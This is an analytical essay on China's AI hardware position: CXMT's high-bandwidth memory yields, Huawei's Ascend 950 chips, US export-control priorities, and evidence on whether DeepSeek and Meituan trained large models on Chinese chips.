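In April 2025, the analyst Ray Wang estimated in *Mapping China's HBM Advances* that CXMT was three to four years behind the leaders, down from the six to eight years he had estimated four months earlier. He expected mass production of HBM3 to begin in the first half of 2026. He cited a 2027 date for HBM3E from Hyundai Motor Securities in Seoul, but thought it was too early to judge. Zakaria was more pessimistic about output at the end of the year, citing some experts' view that CXMT's HBM3 yield would probably not exceed 40% until the second half of 2026.

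The best evidence so far is Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026). Its sources said CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's output worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, and it is likely to cost more than foreign rivals' products. Mass production may begin in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

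Wang's dates for HBM3E look good. The leaders have supplied it since 2024, so mass production in 2027 would put CXMT about three years behind. But if CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, the real gap is wider than that. His forecast for HBM3 looks too optimistic, since *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. The Reuters figure, a yield of 20 to 30%, is for the product after HBM3, so it does not directly test Zakaria's forecast of HBM3 yields, but it is roughly what a pessimist would have expected.

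Yields could still improve quickly. If CXMT's stacks have eight layers and all the losses occur layer by layer, its yield implies a success rate of 82 to 86% per layer, against about 96% for SK Hynix. Raising the per-layer rate from 82 to 90% would more than double the number of good stacks. Reuters reported that CXMT had already sent customers a second version with changes meant to raise the yield.

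CXMT also already makes a lot of ordinary DRAM. Its share of global DRAM revenue rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026). SemiAnalysis calculated that CXMT could make tens of millions of HBM stacks from less than half of its wafers if it converted its production lines. It forecasts that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

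Prices also point to a shortage. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, but general demand for AI chips, or higher prices for all kinds of memory, must account for some of the increase. The price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, had risen by a third since January, from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, while that of the 910C, which uses eight stacks of HBM, had risen by only about 22%.

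The new price also removes one of the 950DT's advantages. At the $20,000 Epoch had guessed, the chip matched Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar, but now that the 950DT is priced at $37,000, the B300 offers nearly twice as much.

### How Huawei divided the 950

Huawei designed the 950 around the memory it could get. Both versions use the same logic dies, but the 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second.

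Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT suit different stages of inference. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, so it can use each value it fetches from memory for many tokens, and slow memory does little harm. In the second, decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time and has to go back to memory for each one. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training.

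Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and presents it as a kind of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of DRAM. An image said to show the chip has the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. The timing fits as well, since Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT could make LPDDR in quantity but hardly any HBM. Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output follows from this division of memory:

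| Chip | Memory speed (TB/s) | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 1.6 | LPDDR-type memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | 3.2 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | 4 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | 4 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 950PR makes up half of the chips but provides only about 31% of their combined memory speed. SemiAnalysis had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei has partly addressed that objection by using the slow chips only for work that suits them, but every answer still requires the decode stage, which needs HBM.

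The two rows for the 950DT are the least certain. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Its estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast wafer numbers only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters. It may still be too high, because Downing found no Chinese HBM in volume in November. Epoch also assumes that these chips have 96 gigabytes of memory, in four stacks of eight layers, because CXMT is more likely to manage eight layers than the twelve that the 144-gigabyte version needs. At a success rate of 84% per layer, 25% of eight-layer stacks would work, compared with 12% of twelve-layer stacks.

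### Huawei's own memory

Huawei still has not said who makes the 950's memory, and CXMT is only one candidate. In April 2025, Patel told Schneider on ChinaTalk that SiCarrier had bought about $2.5 billion of equipment for an HBM factory for SMIC and Huawei. Epoch's estimate counts only CXMT and XMC as Chinese suppliers, so it leaves out any HBM that factory now makes.

Huawei is also working on a more ambitious design, which it is due to present on 16 February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading conference on chip design. 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, reports that the design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. Running at 4 gigabits per second each, they would carry as much data as HBM4's 2,048 connections do at 8. Huawei has not published a speed, but using more, slower connections would make sense for a country that has trouble making fast base dies.

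Huawei joins the design's five layers while they are still whole wafers, using hybrid bonding, which connects copper directly to copper. According to Epoch AI, the export controls do not cover machines for bonding whole wafers. But bonding whole wafers prevents Huawei from picking out the good dies before stacking them. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 59% of five-layer stacks will have no bad die, even with perfect bonding.

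ISSCC accepts only designs with measurements from real silicon, as 李 points out, so Huawei must have at least a working sample, though that is still far from a product. Bloomberg could not establish how close the design was to commercial production, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), and 王 found no clear link between the design and the memory in the 950. The design weakens Zakaria's view that hybrid bonding and other alternatives to standard HBM were "nowhere near adoption", but only slightly until Huawei ships the memory.

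### When memory stops being the main limit

Epoch AI expects memory to matter less as CXMT expands. It compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, and splits the gap into the amount of usable memory and the computing power that each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, which accounts for most of its lead. By 2028 Epoch expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much, but Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much calculation per gigabyte as Huawei's. Nvidia's lead in computing power would therefore only halve, even though its lead in memory would fall by a factor of more than six. Epoch calculates that Huawei would still produce only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, a scenario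 Epoch considers implausible.

The figure of nine is the less certain of the two for 2028, because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Early reports gave a terabyte, more recent ones as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch uses 256. If Nvidia puts more memory in each chip, it will get less computing power per gigabyte. Huawei could also add more logic to each chip to make better use of its memory, but then it might run short of SMIC's wafers rather than memory.

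### Memory controls or equipment controls

In the October 2025 interview on ChinaTalk, Schneider asked McGuire to rank the export controls he would most worry about seeing eased. McGuire put HBM first, calling it Huawei's "number one constraint", and credited Patel with the point. He put manufacturing tools second because he thought China could still buy enough of them to expand production at 7 nanometres, and he saw no reason to risk easing those controls. Schneider did not give his own ranking.

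McGuire worried that Washington might give up the HBM controls in a negotiation. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing had already asked for this in trade talks, but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC. The request is good evidence that the memory ban hurt, although negotiators may ask for whatever they think they can get.

On ChinaTalk in April 2025, Patel criticized the order in which Washington had acted. It had just stopped sales of the H20, while SMIC and CXMT could still buy advanced machines. He said the government should have banned the equipment first, since the chip ban took revenue from Nvidia and left China free to build up its own production. O'Laughlin added that all the equipment suppliers were reporting early orders from China. But an equipment ban takes years to have an effect, while a memory ban takes effect as soon as the stockpile runs out. Wang thought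 CXMT had stockpiled enough machines to keep going through 2026 or 2027, so banning equipment in April 2025 would have done little to reduce Huawei's output in 2026.

How much an equipment ban could achieve depends on why CXMT's yields are low. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its DRAM lines to HBM, and that well-aimed sanctions could slow the conversion "massively". Zakaria thinks Chinese toolmakers can already supply many of the machines, and that CXMT mostly needs practice until it reaches the generations that require EUV. If he is right, new limits on etching machines would achieve little, and most of the controls' effect would come from the existing ban on EUV. The yield figures Reuters reported are consistent with both explanations, because poor tools and inexperienced engineers both produce bad stacks.

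McGuire's ranking is right for 2026, when every additional HBM stack lets Huawei finish more chips, but it is less convincing for 2028. If Epoch is right, the weakness of Huawei's chips will increasingly hold the company back by then. The chips are weak largely because SMIC cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, so Patel's case for equipment controls gets stronger with time. However, Washington would have to act well before 2028 for new controls to make much difference.

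## Whether Chinese labs can train frontier models on domestic chips

However many Ascends Huawei makes, a lab can train a large model on them only if thousands of chips can work together for weeks. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in April 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, the stored values that training adjusts. In a standard training set-up, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes of memory: the value itself, the latest correction to it, a more precise copy and two running averages. V4-Pro would therefore need roughly 26 terabytes, so it would take about 200 Ascend 910Cs just to hold the model during training.

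The fast chips have to wait for the slow ones at every step, and a broken link can stop the whole job. The lab also needs software that keeps the chips busy, and this has given Huawei's customers the most trouble.

### CloudMatrix

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, which Patel described to Schneider on ChinaTalk in April 2025, is a 16-rack system of 384 Ascend 910C chips. About 6,000 optical transceivers send data between the chips as light. Patel's figures put the system's power use at nearly four times that of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, though he summarized it as two to three times. He estimated its performance at two to three times that of the Nvidia rack, so Huawei's system uses roughly 1.3 to 2 times as much energy for the same work.

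The networking impressed Patel most. Huawei had removed the most expensive chip from each transceiver, which made the transceivers cheaper and faster but somewhat less reliable. He thought good engineering could solve the reliability problem. It has to be solved because large clusters use so many transceivers. A cluster of 50,000 910Cs would fill 130 CloudMatrix systems and contain about 780,000 transceivers. If each failed once in a million hours, there would be a failure every 77 minutes. After each failure, the software has to route around the fault or restart from the last saved copy of the model.

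In October 2025, Schneider put the case for such systems to McGuire, which he attributed to "Huawei fanboys" who think racks matter more than chips. McGuire replied on ChinaTalk that putting 15,000 chips in a rack gives little advantage if Huawei can make only four racks. His answer is good for national totals but matters less for a single training run. SemiAnalysis counted 653,000 910Cs in 2025, enough for 1,700 CloudMatrix systems. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, so about six would hold 50,000 chips.

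### CUDA and CANN

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which the company released in 2007 and which works only on its hardware. Most developers now write in PyTorch, a free Python framework, and CUDA connects PyTorch to the chip. In *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, written for ChinaTalk in 2025, Mary Clare McMahon explained that leaving CUDA is hard because a developer usually has to rewrite a lot of code and loses Nvidia's finely tuned libraries and a large community that answers questions.

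McMahon found that Huawei is trying three ways around this. The first is to build its own software, with CANN replacing CUDA and MindSpore replacing PyTorch. The second is an adapter, torch_npu, that lets PyTorch programs run on Ascends. The adapter sits outside PyTorch's main code, and changes to that code aren't automatically tested with it, so an update can break it. The third is ONNX, a common file format for finished models that McMahon compares to PDF. A lab can train a model on Nvidia chips, export it to ONNX and run it on Ascends, although some operations don't convert cleanly.

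Developers complained about CANN. An intern whose company could spare only 910Bs for interns called the work "a road full of pitfalls" and could rarely find solutions online. A Huawei researcher told the Financial Times that CANN made the chips "difficult and unstable to use". Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to help rewrite their training code. These accounts are anecdotal but consistent. One commenter thought CANN would not be mature until 2027. McMahon concluded that Huawei's most immediate opportunity was in running models, since a lab could do that on Ascends and still train on Nvidia chips.

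Patel thought much more highly of Huawei's software than McMahon did. He told Schneider that it was better than AMD's and that Huawei's software engineers were arguably as good as Nvidia's. Both could be right, because McMahon was comparing Huawei with Nvidia rather than AMD, and excellent engineers can still have an immature product that outsiders struggle to use.

McMahon's conclusion about running models has held up well. TrendForce reports that several Chinese chipmakers supported V4 on the day of its release. Previously, only Nvidia had managed this, and other chipmakers typically took months. According to a Chinese blogger quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), DeepSeek made this easier by writing low-level programs in TileLang, which developers can compile for different chips.

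The best evidence on training software comes from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which worked with Huawei to train V4-Pro further on 910Cs. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak performance used in training, rose from 11.67% with the standard open-source settings to 34.22% after tuning.

Their measurements support both Patel's praise for the network and the developers' complaints. Communication took 52% of the chips' working time before tuning, but part of that was time spent waiting for chips that had more work. V4-Pro sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts, and this traffic took less than 8% of the time, which the engineers credit to Huawei's fast links. The software was much less efficient. A single training step launched more than 206,000 small programs, called kernels, many of which only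 moved data or converted it between formats.

The engineers merged some of these kernels and had an AI agent rewrite others. The agent made the main attention kernels 9 to 24% faster and one normalisation kernel nearly 12 times faster. McMahon suggested in 2025 that AI might help Huawei close the software gap this way. *ForgeTrain* (2026) also describes using AI to build training software for Ascends, though the models it covers on those chips have at most about a billion parameters.

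### Pangu and DeepSeek's R2

Huawei has pre-trained its own large models on Ascend chips. Its paper *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend processors. *Pangu Ultra MoE*, published a month later, describes training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 processors at 30% utilisation.

The dispute over Pangu's origin concerns a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI argued that its parameters were suspiciously similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which would mean Huawei had built on Alibaba's model instead of starting from scratch. Huawei denied this. If HonestAGI was right, Pangu Pro is evidence only that Ascends can continue training another company's model. The accusation does not cover the two Ultra models, but it is a reason to want evidence from companies that don't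 sell Ascends.

DeepSeek is one such company, and its first attempt reportedly failed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Ascends, even with Huawei engineers on site. The reports attributed the failure to unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference. It has not said how many chips it used.

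ChinaTalk's article on V4 cites a report from the Chinese news site 36Kr that is probably about the same trouble. According to 36Kr, DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while it was adapting to different chips, and moving its training software to Ascends helped delay V4. Huawei's success with Pangu Ultra only months earlier suggests that engineers who knew the hardware intimately could train models on it, but an outside lab, even a very good one with Huawei's help, apparently could not yet do the same.

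### DeepSeek V4

For each token, V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens give:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

DeepSeek does not say which chips it used for this work. McGuire found the silence notable because DeepSeek had named its chips for the previous model, V3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), he wrote that US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk agrees that the chips were Nvidia's, at first with a "probably" and later in the same article without one. But it describes DeepSeek as stuck with Hoppers, the generation before Blackwell, which does not fit the officials' account.

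Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to Reuters journalist Baptista. The American claim could still be true, since DeepSeek could have used both kinds of chip. Flash needed only about a quarter as many operations as Pro, and Huawei's "part" could be anything from a short post-training run to most of the work. In its report on V4, the South China Morning Post wrote that cutting-edge Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. V4 is therefore good evidence that Ascends can run a leading model, but weak evidence that they can pre-train one.

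The Shenzhen project shows that Ascends can do V4's post-training. According to the city government, the team used at least 1,000 910Cs and adjusted every parameter of V4-Pro. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that the model's average score on operations research problems, such as scheduling and routing, rose from 70% to 77%.

In a much smaller stability test, the same engineers trained V4-Flash on 128 processors for 800 steps, and no step failed. Each processor had 64 gigabytes of memory, half as much as a 910C, so they were probably counting single dies and using 64 whole chips. The run covered at most 840 million tokens, while DeepSeek had pre-trained Flash on about 38,000 times as many. A run that short provides little evidence about whether a cluster of tens of thousands of chips would keep running for months.

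### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

The strongest case for Ascend training comes from Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. Its *LongCat-2.0* has 1.6 trillion parameters, about as many as V4-Pro, with about 48 billion active for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, which again comes to about 10²⁵ operations, and says it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy during the run. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan trained the model from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips.

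The model is also good. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scores 59.5%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6% but well below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that LongCat also beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test and a multilingual version of it.

Meituan has not named the chipmaker. Outsiders infer that the chips are 910Cs from clues such as the network speed and the 64 gigabytes of memory per die, according to XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. It adds that reports of the cluster's size range from the order of 10,000 chips to 60,000.

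If LongCat was trained on 910Cs, its chips were designed in China but probably not made entirely there, because many 910Cs contain TSMC dies and nearly all contain foreign memory. In that case, LongCat is good evidence that a Chinese company can train a large model without Nvidia chips, but not proof that SMIC and CXMT could supply the chips and memory for the next cluster.

### What 50,000 chips could train

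A cluster of the size Meituan reported could in principle do a much bigger run. Zakaria's conversion, which rates the 910C at about three quarters of an H100, implies roughly 0.75 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second; other published figures are closer to 0.8 × 10¹⁵. At the higher speed and the Shenzhen team's 34% utilisation, 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) give:

50,000 × 0.8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations

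That would be enough for most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The 34% utilisation figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from a post-training project that used perhaps a fiftieth as many chips, and utilisation usually falls as clusters grow. Meituan's figures suggest a much lower rate. The company says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days", so at least two million. If each accelerator was a whole 910C, 10²⁵ operations over two million accelerator-days is only about 7% of peak. The true rate may be higher because the operation count leaves out some attention calculations, and the 7% would double if Meituan counted each die separately.

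| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | V4-Pro post-training, after tuning | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% | Pangu Ultra MoE pre-training | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 12% | V4-Pro post-training, before tuning | 0.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 7% | LongCat-2.0 pre-training, if the chips were 910Cs | 0.2 × 10²⁶ |

Even at 7%, the cluster could train a model like V4-Pro in about 40 days. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than a year, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

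### Experiments, customers and the one-lab scenario

A lab that has enough chips for one such run still needs chips for its other work. Kaplan credits most of the recent progress in model capabilities to better algorithms, and calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, most of which never become products. According to the 36Kr report that ChinaTalk translated, DeepSeek postponed V4's training in generating images and other media, mainly because it was short of computing power and cash.

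Serving a model to customers can soon take more computation than training it did. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a third as many as training. V4-Pro would match the computation used in its pre-training after processing 99 trillion tokens of input and output. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in 99 days. Inference would take even more chip time than these figures suggest, because the chips often sit idle while they wait for data from memory.

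DeepSeek ran into this problem as soon as it released V4. It told customers that a shortage of high-end computing power limited the Pro version's service. It expected to cut the price once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year. McGuire argued that V4's low price was irrelevant if DeepSeek could not serve the model to many people.

McGuire had conceded to Schneider that China might support one serious AI company by giving it everything. He wondered whether DeepSeek could keep making good models this way for a year or two while the rest of the industry suffered. He did not expect it to last, because the computing power that new models need is growing faster than Chinese chip production, and he thought the problem would be worse for the models of 2028 and 2029.

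McGuire's scenario involves more sacrifice than China would need to make for training alone. Fifty thousand 910Cs have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s, or some 4% of the Chinese-designed computing power in Zakaria's count. Meituan could apparently assemble a cluster like that without a national plan to deprive its rivals of chips. Concentrating chips in one lab would help it much more with running experiments and serving customers than with training, but Beijing would have to take those chips from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have their own customers.

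DeepSeek's experience is also evidence against making one lab the national champion. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek had to prove that Chinese chips work, while other labs used smuggled Nvidia chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. It believes this made DeepSeek lose money and staff, and probably led to the failed run that delayed V4 by months.

A Chinese lab with Nvidia chips can train on them, where the software is mature, and leave its Ascends for inference, as DeepSeek seems to have done for most of V4. Zakaria thinks Chinese companies use about a million H100-equivalents of computing power abroad, which is some 27 times the computing power of the 50,000-chip cluster. If Washington's November 2026 rule cuts off much of that supply, labs will have to move training onto Ascends that they also need to serve customers.

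McGuire argues that closing the remaining loopholes in export controls would widen the American lead from months to years. That is harder to believe for any single model, since Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 without Nvidia chips and came close to American models on some tests. His argument is stronger for the industry as a whole, because tighter controls would leave Chinese labs with fewer chips for experiments and customers, even if one lab could still complete a large training run.
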